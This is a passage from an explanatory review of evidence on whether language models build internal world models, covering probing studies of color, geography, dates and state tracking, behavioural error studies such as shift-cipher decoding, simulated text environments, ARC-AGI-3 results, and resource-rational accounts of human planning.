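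On samples of 122 English descriptions, the scores of five text-only models peaked at 0.20 to 0.26 and fell to between 0.08 and 0.17 by the last layer. These scores show that the models still don't organize color descriptions mainly by appearance. We can't tell from them whether models have improved since 2021, because this score and Kendall's $\tau$ are different measures.

For three of the five, the match peaked in the initial vectors, before attention had mixed in any context. The best match therefore came from the separate words, and further processing weakened it. Descriptions with a basic color word, such as "bright red", peaked at 0.31 to 0.41, while those without one, such as "dull teal", stayed below 0.10.

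A trained probe could still tell warm colors from cool ones with up to 96.7% accuracy. Loyola and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that a layer's match with perceived color predicts how well the model does on color tasks. Only 12.5% of their 120 correlations were statistically significant, when about 5% would be expected by chance, and the tasks measured what their probes could do with the vectors rather than how well the model itself did. They did not intervene on the models, so these results also concern only the information condition.

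Singh and Chopra (2026), in *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations*, found a clearer pattern by giving models color codes such as "#9B081A" instead of words. In the middle layers, the colors formed a circle much like an artist's color wheel, but the circle faded toward the output. The models' representations of musical pitch, emotions and tastes also had some of the structure that people perceive in them. But a color code already specifies the amounts of red, green and blue, so some of the circle may come from the input. Singh and Chopra describe where the patterns appear but don't test whether the models use them.

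### Places and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for an actual map of the world in Llama 2, Meta's family of models with 7 to 70 billion weights. They used the base models, so what they found came from next-token prediction.

Gurnee and Tegmark collected the names of about 40,000 places around the world, with their latitudes and longitudes, and made similar lists for the United States and New York City. Three more lists gave the death years of historical figures, the release dates of songs, films and books, and the publication dates of newspaper headlines. They ran each name or headline through the model, recorded the vector at its last token, and trained linear probes to predict the coordinates or the date. More flexible probes did hardly any better.

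A good fit might still be misleading. Suppose the model records only which country a place is in. A probe could then compute

$$\widehat{\text{latitude}}(x) = \sum_{c} \text{latitude}_c \; m_c(x)$$

where $m_c(x)$ is 1 if place $x$ is in country $c$ and 0 otherwise, and $\text{latitude}_c$ is the latitude of the country's center. Lille and Marseille would both land in the middle of France. The fit would be good because most of the world's variation in latitude lies between countries, but the map would belong to the probe, which had learned from the experimenters where each country is.

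Gurnee and Tegmark therefore trained further probes with a whole country left out, then tested them on that country. They did the same with states, boroughs, centuries, decades and years. For each item, the error in the table is the share of other items that the probe placed closer to that item's true position than it placed the item itself, so guessing would give 0.5.

| What the probe predicts | $R^2$, 7 billion weights | $R^2$, 70 billion weights | Error, 70 billion | Error with the group left out |
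|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Places in the United States | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| Places in New York City | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| Years of death | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Headlines | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.20 |

For dates, leaving out a century or a decade made almost no difference, which suggests that the model arranges them along something like a continuous line. The results for places are weaker. The probes usually put a missing country in the right direction from the others but at the wrong distance, and they did little better than chance on a missing borough of New York. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has its own coordinates. The model might instead store memberships at several levels, such as continent, region and country, which would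 also put a missing country in roughly the right part of the map.

### Geometry in word counts

Gatti and colleagues (2022), in *Spatial representations without spatial computations*, discuss evidence that counts of which words occur together, which require no neural network, are enough to recover some properties of geographical maps. People mention neighboring towns together more often than distant ones, so the counts partly reflect distance.

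Singh and Chopra cite a more general explanation from 2026, which traces such patterns to symmetries in these counts. The months of the year show how this could work. Suppose that how often two months appear near each other depends only on how far apart they are in the calendar, and falls off smoothly with that distance. The best way to summarize the whole table of counts with two numbers per month is then to give month $k$ the coordinates

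$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi k}{12},\ \sin\frac{2\pi k}{12}\right)$$

which puts the months in order around a circle. A system could arrive at this circle without representing the Earth's orbit or anything else about why the seasons repeat.

A map learned from word counts can still be accurate. The counts follow geography because people live, trade and travel in real places, and Llama 2 had to learn this pattern, since the name "Lille" doesn't reveal the city's latitude. Its map is also much better than those from earlier studies of simple word statistics, which Gurnee and Tegmark note had covered only a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations. But if the map comes from word counts, it is more likely that it could form as a by-product of learning which words go together, whether or not the model ever uses it to work out where something is.

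### Whether the model uses its map

In the first version of their paper, Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that language models learn "literal world models". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected in *Muddles about models* that "correlations aren't causal, semantic models". He had little doubt about the results but disputed this interpretation of them. In a later version, Gurnee and Tegmark claim only the "basic ingredients of a world model", and warn that a probe may combine simpler features that the model uses separately.

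Gurnee and Tegmark tested whether models use these representations. They searched for single units whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as a probe, and found one in the smallest model that tracked release dates. They then gave the model a sentence saying that a famous work "was written in 19" and held the unit at different values. This could change the decade the model predicted for a song, a film and a book, so that unit meets the use condition.

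The evidence for places is less direct. When the researchers set one place unit to zero, the model became worse at predicting the next word mainly in descriptions of tropical climates. With another, it became worse at predicting "Europe", for instance after a phrase about Mount Etna as one of the tallest active volcanoes. These examples come from the ten worst-affected passages for each unit, so they don't show how common the effect was. The same test on two date units mostly affected predictions of the first words of song and album titles, which have no obvious connection with dates.

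None of these experiments edits the map as a whole. A fuller test would shift the vector for Lille toward the Baltic, then ask the model which country Lille is in, which cities are nearby, and which way to travel to Paris. If all the answers changed to fit the new location, the model would be using positions on a map. If only the country changed, it would more likely be using a list of which cities belong to which country. Llama 2 clearly carries information about where places are, but there is little evidence that it uses that information as a map.

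### Objects that change during a text

Lille's location is fixed, but a cup in a story about a kitchen may change places several times. To follow the story, a model has to combine the sentences so far into a current state that no single sentence describes.

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, took pretrained models and trained them further on either Alchemy, a set of instructions for pouring and mixing colored liquids in beakers, or TextWorld, a set of text adventure games. They then used linear probes to predict the final state from the models' vectors. For T5, the probes predicted the complete state correctly in 14.3% of cases in Alchemy and 53.8% in TextWorld.

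The lower figure is better than it looks, because one wrong beaker makes the whole state count as wrong. A probe that was right about each beaker 75% of the time would get all seven right only about 13% of the time. Still, T5's record of the beakers was far less complete than Othello-GPT's record of its board.

Li, Nye and Andreas also changed the vectors directly, and the text the models then wrote changed in predictable ways. Their study therefore offers evidence on both conditions, though only in two small domains. *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) reports that adding the true state to the training text for Alchemy produced a model that was better at both reporting the state and predicting the text. The ordinary model had evidently missed some information that would have helped it predict the text. Experiments on planning tasks suggest that a model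 may also leave out parts of a situation that don't matter for its goal.

A model must also track which fact belongs to which object. Millière and Buckner describe one mechanism for this that researchers have found in language models. If a text describes a cup in the sink and a plate on the shelf, the model adds one tag (a vector) to its representations of "cup" and "sink", and a different tag to those of "plate" and "shelf". It can then locate the cup by finding the place with the same tag. The tags have no meaning of their own, so the same method works for any objects and places.

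### Shuffles combined in groups

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, studied how a language model works out the final state from a series of changes. Their models read a series of rearrangements of a few objects and gave the order after each one. Many other tasks reduce to this one, and with five objects it is general enough to stand in for tracking any system with a finite number of states.

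A model could work through the shuffles in order, one per layer. It could also use the shortcut that exists for every finite automaton, and combine neighboring shuffles in ever larger groups. If $a_t$ is the shuffle at step $t$, the vector there should contain, after layer $\ell$,

$$a_{t-2^{\ell}+1} \cdots a_{t-1}\, a_t$$

which is the joint effect of the last $2^\ell$ shuffles. The two methods leave different traces. If the model works in order, each further layer lets a probe read the correct order for one more step. With the shortcut, each layer doubles the number of steps, so the third layer covers eight and the fourth sixteen.

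The researchers also used activation patching, which copies internal activity from one run of a model into another. They changed the first shuffle in a series, which changed the final order, and then restored parts of the original activity. If the original answer returned, the restored parts had contributed to it.

Across several sizes and designs, the models learned one of two methods. The first closely resembled the shortcut. The second began with parity, which is whether a rearrangement takes an even or odd number of swaps of two objects. Parity rules out half of the possible orders, or 60 of the 120 for five objects. The models then found the right order among the rest by combining shuffles, as in the shortcut. This method was sometimes less reliable on long series. Which method a model learned depended largely on chance, although the researchers could influence it with a suitable task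 earlier in training. They found no sign that any model worked through the shuffles in order.

With this shortcut, the vector at the twentieth step after the third layer encodes what the last eight shuffles do to any starting order, but not yet where the objects are. A probe for the current order would fail at this layer, even though the model was partway to a correct answer.

Patching the vectors changed the answers, so these models meet the use condition. But the researchers trained them to report the correct order after every shuffle, which ordinary text almost never does. Li, Guo and Andreas suggest that pretrained models might use similar mechanisms to follow stories, code or games, since models sometimes reuse existing circuits when they learn a related task. Their experiments are consistent with this suggestion but do not establish it.

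### Exact sums from partial rules

Studies of arithmetic have found language models that rely heavily on partial facts about the answer. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin et al., 2024) examined how several models, including versions of Llama 3, do simple sums. It found many units that each follow a rule of thumb. One might respond when the answer falls within a certain range, another when one of the numbers has a certain last digit, and each makes the answers that fit its rule more likely. No single rule gives the sum, but together they usually favor the right answer. When the researchers switched off the units whose rules applied to a problem, the models did worse on it, so the models were using these rules.

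In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's chatbots, adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the size of the sum, while another computed the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together, these can determine the exact answer. For example, if the estimate narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, only 95 ends in 5. The researchers checked their account by suppressing parts of the network and seeing how the output changed.

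Rules like these carry true information about the numbers, and the model combines it correctly, so they are more than patterns in wording. Someone who learned in school to carry a one can add numbers of any length by repeating the same step, but a network that relies on particular ranges and endings may need new rules for longer numbers, much as Othello-GPT seems to need separate rules for different parts of the board.

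When asked how it found the answer, Claude described adding the 6 and the 9 and carrying the one. People explain addition this way, so a model trained on their explanations could learn to repeat them while computing the sum differently.

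## What the successes and errors of large models reveal

Probes and edits require a model's weights, which companies often keep private for their leading models. Outsiders can still study how these models behave, much as psychologists study people. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) recommends several methods from psychology, including the study of systematic errors.

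Errors can help researchers tell heuristics from a world model, because the two can give the same right answers but often go wrong in different ways. A pupil who writes 85 for 36 + 59 has probably added the columns and forgotten to carry, while one who writes 100 has probably rounded. Researchers can test a language model in a similar way by changing something that should matter for one method but not for another, then checking whether accuracy changes.

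### Common tasks and probable answers

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) infer what language models will do well from the problem that shaped them, which is mainly next-token prediction (autoregression). They compare this to how an animal's abilities reflect the problems it faces. Clark's nutcracker, which hides thousands of seeds each year and has to find them months later, does better on tests of spatial memory than the scrub jay, a related bird that relies less on stored seeds. The researchers therefore expected models to do better on tasks that are common in internet text than on rare tasks that are no harder. They also expected better results when the right answer is a probable piece of text, even if the question has only one right answer.

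Bayes' rule explains why the probability of the answer could matter:

$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}) \propto P(\text{question} \mid \text{answer})\; P(\text{answer})$$

If only one answer fits the question, the first factor on the right should be zero for all the others, so how common each answer is should make no difference. But a network's estimate of that factor is never perfect. Suppose a model is decoding a message that ends in "owl", and the coded letters favor "owl" over "own" by 20 to 1. If "own" is 1,000 times as likely as "owl" to end the sentence, the model's overall odds will favor "own" by 50 to 1. GPT-4 made this mistake with a message about building a bridge "of their owl", writing "own" instead of "owl".

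McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-4 on decoding shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "cat" becomes "dbu". They tested all 25 possible shifts, giving the model the size of the shift and an example each time. Someone who decodes one shift by counting back through the alphabet can decode any of them. But shifts of 1, 3 and 13 are much more common online than the rest. A shift of 1 is the simplest example, Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, and people on internet forums use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers.

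GPT-4 decoded 82% of the messages with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. It decoded about half with a shift of 13, and under 3% with each of the remaining shifts. Its accuracy doesn't match frequency perfectly, since 13 was the most common shift in the web text that the researchers checked. They suggest that GPT-4's training data may have contained a different mix of documents.

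GPT-4 put 80% of word lists into alphabetical order correctly, but only 32% into reverse alphabetical order, which is mentioned about 150 times less often in web text. Ascending and descending order are mentioned about equally often, and GPT-4 sorted numbers about equally well in both directions (82% and 80%), so sorting in reverse was not difficult in itself.

To test how an answer's probability affects accuracy, McCoy and colleagues kept the shift at 13 and varied the hidden sentences. Some came from news stories, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" Others were scrambled word strings, such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" GPT-4 decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences and 13% of the scrambled ones. The same effect appears in counting. According to Ku and colleagues, GPT-4 was right 97% of the time when a list contained 30 letters, but only 17% when it contained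 29, a number that people write less often.

Some errors had almost nothing to do with the message. GPT-4 turned a sentence about a university professor, encoded with a shift of 10, into the opening of Hamlet's most famous speech. In a message encoded with a shift of 2, it wrote "decryption" instead of "decision", apparently because its instructions were about ciphers. GPT-4 had recognized the task and produced fluent English, but it could not decode the messages correctly.

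The effect of probable answers is weak evidence against a world model, because a system with an accurate model could also favor the likelier answer when the input was unclear, as a person does when reading a smudged letter. The gap in performance between a shift of 2 and a shift of 3 is more revealing, because both need the same alphabet and the same operation. It suggests that GPT-4 learned a few shifts separately from examples, much as Othello-GPT seems to have learned separate rules for different rows of the board.

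GPT-4 may still have been able to decode a shift of 2. McCoy and colleagues claim only that some tasks are harder for language models than others. They used simple prompts, so their results don't show how well GPT-4 would have done with one that led it through the alphabet letter by letter.

### The same tests on a model trained to reason

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of these tests on a preview version of o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason before answering. On the original tests, o1 did about equally well on the common and rare versions of all five tasks. GPT-4 had formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 76% accuracy and from the second letters with 3%, while o1 scored 100% and 99.9%.

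Scores this high can hide a difference in difficulty, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse order. It decoded probable sentences about equally well with shifts of 12 and 13, but did better with 13 when the sentences were less probable. It also produced many more reasoning tokens for the rare versions of the cipher and acronym tasks, though not for the other three. The probability of the answer still had a large effect. On the cipher, o1's accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable.

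So o1 had something much closer to a general procedure than GPT-4 did, but it applied the procedure less reliably when the text was unusual. Next-token prediction could still be responsible for this lower reliability, since the model also generates its chain of thought token by token. The improvement shows how much a model's errors depend on its later training. A preview from September 2024 is a poor guide to how often a model of late 2026 makes such mistakes, especially if the model can write and run a short program to decode the message.

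### Pianos, bosses and bakeries

A test of knowledge is more informative if a probable answer gives no advantage. Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues (2024), in *Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)*, built such a test from pairs of contexts and pairs of conclusions. In one item, a piano is in front of Ali, who turns either left or right. After a left turn the piano is on Ali's right, and after a right turn it is on Ali's left. Let $C_1$ and $C_2$ be the two contexts, and $T_1$ and $T_2$ the conclusions that match them. A model gets full marks only if

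$$P(T_1 \mid C_1) > P(T_1 \mid C_2) \qquad \text{and} \qquad P(T_2 \mid C_2) > P(T_2 \mid C_1)$$

and half marks if only one of these holds. Each comparison has the same conclusion on both sides, so it doesn't matter how common that sentence is. The ball-and-box prompts changed the words and kept the situation the same, whereas EWoK changes the situation and keeps nearly all the words.

The test has 4,374 items in 11 domains, ranging from who is whose boss to whether an object is rolling or sliding. Ivanova and colleagues published results in May 2024 for 20 open models with 1.3 to 70 billion weights, most of them base models. The best model scored 80%, compared with 95% for people. Models were weakest on physical and spatial relations. They averaged 62% on spatial relations, where the best model reached 75% and people scored 96%. They did best on social interactions, averaging 86%.

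These averages look better than they are because guessing earns 50%. If a model knows a share $k$ of the comparisons and guesses the rest, its expected score is

$$k + \frac{1-k}{2}$$

A model that knew 24% of the comparisons and guessed on the rest would score 62%, and one that knew 72% would score 86%.

Associations between words may explain part of the difference. "Polite" goes with "respecting" and "rude" with "insulting", whatever else is happening. In the piano item, "left" and "right" are equally natural in every combination, so a model has to work out how things look from Ali's new position. A simple method that only compared the words in each context and conclusion scored 39%, but its results across domains predicted where the language models did well, though not where people did. Differences between domains remained after the researchers accounted for word associations, sentence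 length, word frequency and item design, so wording isn't the whole explanation.

Irrelevant details also affected the models. The researchers made five versions of the test with different names, objects and places, and the scores of two models varied by seven percentage points between versions. Changing a name would not affect a model that represented only where Ali and the piano were. People's scores also varied, by two points, and many people wrongly accepted that a bakery to the north of someone would be to the south after that person turned around.

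Most of the 20 models had no later training, so the results are fairly direct evidence of what models of that size learned from next-token prediction. They had learned some spatial relations, but far less reliably than people. One likely reason, according to Ivanova and colleagues, is that writers seldom state what everyone can see. The results are not evidence about today's leading systems, which have had much more training.

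### Predicting the reply of a text world

A model that knows what follows from an action should be able to simulate the environment. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in five text-based environments. An agent types an action, such as opening a drawer, and the environment returns a description of the result. Three of the environments follow fixed rules and cover household chores, science experiments and adventure games. The other two are WebShop, a simulated online store, and a large collection of software tools.

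The researchers trained two base models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, on tens of thousands of recorded exchanges from each environment. The models learned to predict the next reply from the exchange so far and the agent's latest action. The training was still next-token prediction, but on text that pairs every action with its result. The table shows the share of replies predicted word for word by the smaller model and by Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had no such training.

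| Environment | Claude, no examples | Claude, three examples | 7-billion model after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household chores | 65% | 77% | 99.9% |
| Science experiments | 57% | 73% | 98.6% |
| Adventure games | 18% | 49% | 70.6% |
| WebShop | 59% | 57% | 79.1% |
| Software tools | 0% | 0% | 48.9% |

Part of Claude's improvement with examples may come from seeing the wording of the environment's replies. But its scores on chores and experiments suggest that it had already learned a good deal about such situations. This fits Zhu's view that ordinary text can give a model implicit knowledge of the world, and that training on records of interaction improves its predictions of the effects of actions.

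Even a low error rate could still ruin a long simulation. If each reply has a 98.6% chance of being right, 30 replies have only about a 65% chance of containing no error. To measure the effect, Li, Wang and colleagues let agents complete tasks inside the simulation, then replayed the same actions in the real environment. They divided the success rate of these replays by the agent's success rate when working in the real environment from the start. The ratio averaged 96% for chores, 91% for experiments and 92% for adventure games, but only 67% for WebShop.

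The simulations of rule-governed environments were therefore more reliable than the number of errors would suggest. One reason may be that many errors don't affect the outcome. *LLM-Based World Models Can Make Decisions Solely, but Rigorous Evaluations Are Needed* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that success in 31 other environments depended mainly on a few key steps, and much less on the total number of steps. In WebShop the main problem was search results, which no general rule can predict. When the simulation started with real search results, the ratio for GPT-4o rose from 56% to nearly 100%.

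The simulations were also less reliable for weak agents. Li, Wang and colleagues had recorded most of their training data from GPT-4o, so a less capable agent could take actions that the simulator had rarely or never encountered. Detours caused similar failures in some of the taxi networks. In the science environment, the ratio for the weaker GPT-4o-mini was 49% when the simulator had learned from GPT-4o alone, and 81% when it had learned from the same amount of data drawn from four different agents. With the mixed data, however, the ratio for Claude fell from 87% to 75%.

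Predictions like these can help an agent. In WebShop, a purchase ends the task and can't be undone, so the researchers let agents simulate a purchase before making it and continue shopping if the simulation predicted failure. With up to ten checks, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 29.4% to 34.9%. With up to two, GPT-5's rose from 51% to 53.3%. More checks did not reliably help, and some of the smaller gains may be due to chance. Simulations were also useful for training in the science environment, where agents trained on 1,000 simulated successes did as well as agents trained on 1,000 real ones.

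A 7-billion-parameter model can therefore learn how a small world responds to actions if its text records enough of those responses. Agents succeeded about as often in the model's simulation as in the real environment even when the rooms or their layouts were new, so the model hadn't just memorized particular houses. But for chores and experiments, the researchers gave it a full description of the starting state, including things the agent couldn't see, and ordinary text seldom provides such a description.

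### Working out the rules of a new game

A model that simulates household chores can draw on what it has read about drawers and kitchens. The ARC Prize Foundation, which builds tests of general intelligence, tried to remove this advantage in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The test consists of small games on a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells. The player can press a few keys or select a cell, but receives no instructions and must work out the rules and the goal. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar pictures. The foundation keeps most of them private and checks that they differ from one another, so a player can't rely on having seen them. At least two of ten human testers finished each game on their first attempt.

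The score rewards players who need few moves. If a person needs $h$ moves to finish a level and the model needs $a$, the model's score for that level is

$$\min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

A model that takes twice as many moves as a person scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. This scoring penalizes trying everything until something works. Later levels count for more because they combine rules from earlier ones. In a five-level game, a model that matched a person on the introductory level and then got stuck would score about 7%.

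When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the highest score among leading models was 0.5%, from Claude Opus 4.6. Six months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on an adapted one. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to an ARC Prize figure quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. It scored 100% on the adapted setup. The ARC Prize results page also lists scores above 97% for Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon.

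The model would score about 70.3% if it finished every level with 19% more moves than the human baseline, so that score doesn't mean it failed three games in ten. According to ARC Prize, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

A language model probably could not do this without forming some model of each game as it played. Random moves almost never solve the later levels, and facts about the real world are of little use. The player has to infer what each action does from a few observations, then use that to plan. The earlier puzzles in the series, which show a few solved examples and require no exploration, don't demand this. Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3.

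### Where the model of the game is kept

In the standard setup, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes from one move to the next. The adapted setup also preserves its hidden reasoning and condenses long histories. According to OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, ARC Prize prefers a simple setup because it makes a model's shortcomings easier to see and comparisons fairer.

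Software that preserves a model's reasoning can't supply the rules of an unfamiliar game, so GPT-6 Astra must have worked them out. The Next Web headline *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* is therefore only half right to attribute the 99.9% to the surrounding software, or harness. But the 37-point gap suggests that the model often lost something useful when it had to rely on its notes.

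A harness can supply much more than memory. *ARC-AGI-3* describes one that researchers built with a few of the public games in mind. With this harness, Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The adapted setup for GPT-6 Astra seems different, because preserving and condensing earlier reasoning would help with almost any long task.

ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra, in its notes, wrote the rules of each game as logical statements and invented its own shorthand for tracking the state. In one game it recorded the level, the direction a hub was pointing and the lengths of several mechanisms. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, welcomed this as an explicit symbolic world model, which he had long argued AI needed. He added that nobody outside OpenAI knew how robust the ability was or much about how the system worked.

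Written notes are a different kind of evidence from a board inside Othello-GPT. A model's account of its own reasoning can be misleading, as when Claude said it had carried the one. But in the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra has little besides its notes and the current screen to guide its next move, so it probably uses the notes. An experimenter could test this by changing one line of them, such as the direction of the hub, and checking whether the next moves fit the change.

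The model of a game can also be a computer program. ARC Prize awarded its first milestone prize for ARC-AGI-3 to Tufa Labs, whose small open model turned each game into Python variables and investigated it by writing and running code. Tufa Labs later won the year's competition with a score of 72.56%, as Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026*. In such a system, the program takes over part of the network's work of representing the game.

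None of these scores shows what next-token prediction can do alone. The foundation reported in March 2026 that base models without a chain of thought still did poorly on even the earliest puzzles in the series, from 2019. Reinforcement learning may also have included practice on similar games. The foundation suspects this happened with its earlier puzzles, because Gemini 3 used those puzzles' standard color for each number even though the prompt hadn't mentioned colors. Practice could teach a model how to investigate an unfamiliar game, although the model would still have to discover each new game's rules.

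The score counts only moves in the game, so a model can reason at length before each one. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% at a cost of about $18,800 for 55 games, or roughly $340 per game. On the standard setup, raising the model's reasoning effort from medium to maximum increased its score from 38.6% to 62.7% and cut the cost from about $48,000 to $26,000, because the model finished the games in fewer moves.

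## The trade-off between detailed world models and limited resources

GPT-6 Astra could not have finished the ARC-AGI-3 games without working out their rules. Most of the text that language models learn from is far easier to predict. A model can predict nearly every word of a recipe without simulating how the sauce runs off the spoon. Yildirim and Paul suggest that this difference determines how much worldly knowledge a model acquires. They propose that training balances the resources a detailed world model requires against its benefit for tasks common in the training text.

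Yildirim and Paul point out that simulating colliding objects, or a body handling them, may take computations as complex as those of the language model itself. But a coarse simulation is often enough. Someone needs only a rough idea of the slope to predict whether a spilled drink will run left or right, while predicting its exact path takes a much finer simulation. Yildirim and Paul propose using a simulation's level of detail as a measure of worldly knowledge. They expect language models to do well where a coarse simulation would be enough, and to become less accurate as a question requires more detail.

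The idea comes from a branch of psychology called resource-rational analysis. Lieder (2020) defines rationality as using the strategies that make the best of limited time and computation, whereas on the classical view a rational person picks the option with the highest expected value, however much calculation that takes. For example, a shopper who compares three brands of rice instead of thirty may pay a few cents too much but saves ten minutes. In *Resource-rational analysis*, Lieder and Griffiths (2020) argue that resource-rational models can reconcile people's most impressive mental abilities with their apparent irrationality.

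This approach is weak because almost any mistake looks like a sensible use of limited resources if researchers can choose the assumed limits after seeing the behavior. For a study to be convincing, they have to set those limits beforehand and predict something that people might not do.

### Which obstacles people notice in a maze

Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, did this with mazes. Participants saw a grid with a start, a goal and seven blue obstacles, and moved a dot to the goal. The researchers predicted which obstacles each person would take into account. Let $c$ be a set of obstacles, and let $\pi_c$ be the best plan for a simplified maze that contains only those. The value of that simplification is

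$$\text{VOR}(c) = U(\pi_c) - |c|$$

where $U(\pi_c)$ measures how well the plan works in the real maze, and $|c|$ is the number of obstacles in the set. Each step costs one point, so considering an obstacle is worthwhile only if it saves more than one step.

Suppose someone considers two of seven visible obstacles and finds a route of 12 steps, for a total of −14. Considering all seven leads to the same route but a total of −19. Considering only one of the two produces a plan that runs into the other and takes 17 steps, for a total of −18. The best simplification therefore leaves out five obstacles, even though the person can see them.

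In one experiment, 161 people each solved 12 mazes and then rated how aware they had been of each obstacle on a scale from 0 to 1. A rise of one standard deviation in the formula's predicted chance of including an obstacle was associated with a rise of 0.13 in reported awareness.

To test whether people simply remember whatever was close to their route, Ho and colleagues built mazes with obstacles far from the best route but important for finding it. They asked 78 people which of two obstacles had been in the maze they had just solved. The formula predicted people's accuracy, even after the researchers controlled for the memories of two comparison groups, one that looked at the same patterns without planning and one that followed a trail of breadcrumbs along another person's route. In another version, people had to move the mouse over an obstacle to see it, and they tended to inspect the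 ones the formula predicted. The researchers also compared the formula with ten rival explanations, such as an obstacle's distance from the route. A refined version of the formula was among the two most important predictors on all nine of their measures.

The formula describes which simplification is best, but not how anyone finds it. The researchers' program solved each maze with all 128 possible sets of obstacles, which is far more work than planning once with all seven. *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (Chen, Cheyette and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that takes less computation. A person begins to simulate a path, looks where the simulation is heading, and adds an object to the mental picture only when it seems to matter. The paper's model makes useful predictions although it represents only a small share of the objects.

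These results support the trade-off as an account of human planning, but they apply to language models only by analogy. People in the maze study could see every obstacle and chose what to represent for each new maze, whereas much of what a language model can represent is fixed during training, before it receives a prompt.

### Fifty particles of water

People also seem to simplify when they predict how a liquid will flow. In *Modeling human intuitions about liquid flow with particle-based simulation*, Bates, Yildirim and colleagues (2019) showed 65 people images of a liquid suspended above randomly arranged obstacles and asked them to predict how much would end up on each side of a divider. One group saw water and the other saw honey. The researchers compared their answers with simulations that represent a liquid as a collection of particles. Engineers may use millions of particles for this,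 and video games use thousands.

A simulation of water with only 50 particles matched people's average predictions better than a physically accurate simulation did, with a correlation of 0.92 compared to 0.76. This suggests that people run something like a crude simulation, although the crude simulation also slowed the water down, unlike the accurate one, so its better match may not come from having fewer particles. People's predictions about water also matched the accurate simulation of honey better than the accurate simulation of water, with a correlation of 0.83, which suggests that they pictured the water moving too slowly.

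Zhang, Belledonne and colleagues (2023), in *Where does the flow go?*, tested the level of detail more directly. They asked people to watch liquids flow through mazes and report brief slowdowns, but not to predict anything. Coarse predictions of the liquid's path were better than finer ones at explaining which slowdowns people detected.

Bates and colleagues also trained an image-recognition network on 10,000 pictures of water scenes, each labeled with the true outcome but not the flow leading to it. Its answers had a correlation of 0.91 with the accurate simulation, so it predicted water better than people did on this narrow task. But to handle honey, the network needed further training on about 2,500 scenes, whereas the particle model needed only a few changed settings. If a network has to answer only one kind of question, learning to go directly from picture to answer may be a better use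 of limited resources than building a simulator.

### What it is worth to track a position

The walker on a line of positions makes it possible to put numbers on the benefit. The figures below are an illustrative calculation, not results from a trained network. In the long run, the walker spends time at each position in proportion to the number of moves available there. On a line of five positions, these numbers are 2, 3, 3, 3 and 2, so the walker is at one of the ends 4/13 of the time. A predictor that tracks the position has an average loss of

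$$\tfrac{4}{13}\log_2 2 + \tfrac{9}{13}\log_2 3 \approx 1.405 \text{ bits}$$

A predictor that ignores the history can use only the overall frequencies, which are 5/13 for "stay" and 4/13 each for "left" and "right". Its loss is about 1.577 bits.

| | 5 positions | 50 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent at an end | 31% | 2.7% |
| Loss if the predictor ignores history | 1.577 | 1.585 |
| Loss if it tracks the position | 1.405 | 1.569 |
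| Saving per token | 0.172 | 0.016 |

Knowing the walker's position helps prediction only when the walker is at an end, which seldom happens on the longer line. A model of the longer line has to track ten times as many positions, but tracking them improves its predictions less than a tenth as much as on the shorter line.

A predictor that looks only at the previous move needs fewer resources, but on the short line it saves only about 0.012 bits per token, or 7% of the possible saving. Training therefore strongly favors tracking the position on a short line, but only weakly favors any method on a long one.

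The benefit also grows with the amount of training text. Suppose that tracking the position adds $K$ bits to the shortest description of the predictor. Better predictions save that many bits after $K/0.172$ tokens on the short line and $K/0.016$ on the long one, which is about 11 times as many. If $K$ is also ten times as large on the long line, the long line needs about 110 times as many tokens. Whether $K$ grows this much depends on how the network tracks the position. A network with a separate rule for each position would need ten times as many rules, but one that subtracts the number of lefts from the number of rights can use almost the same calculation for a line of any length. Storing the result then takes 5.6 bits on the long line instead of 2.3.

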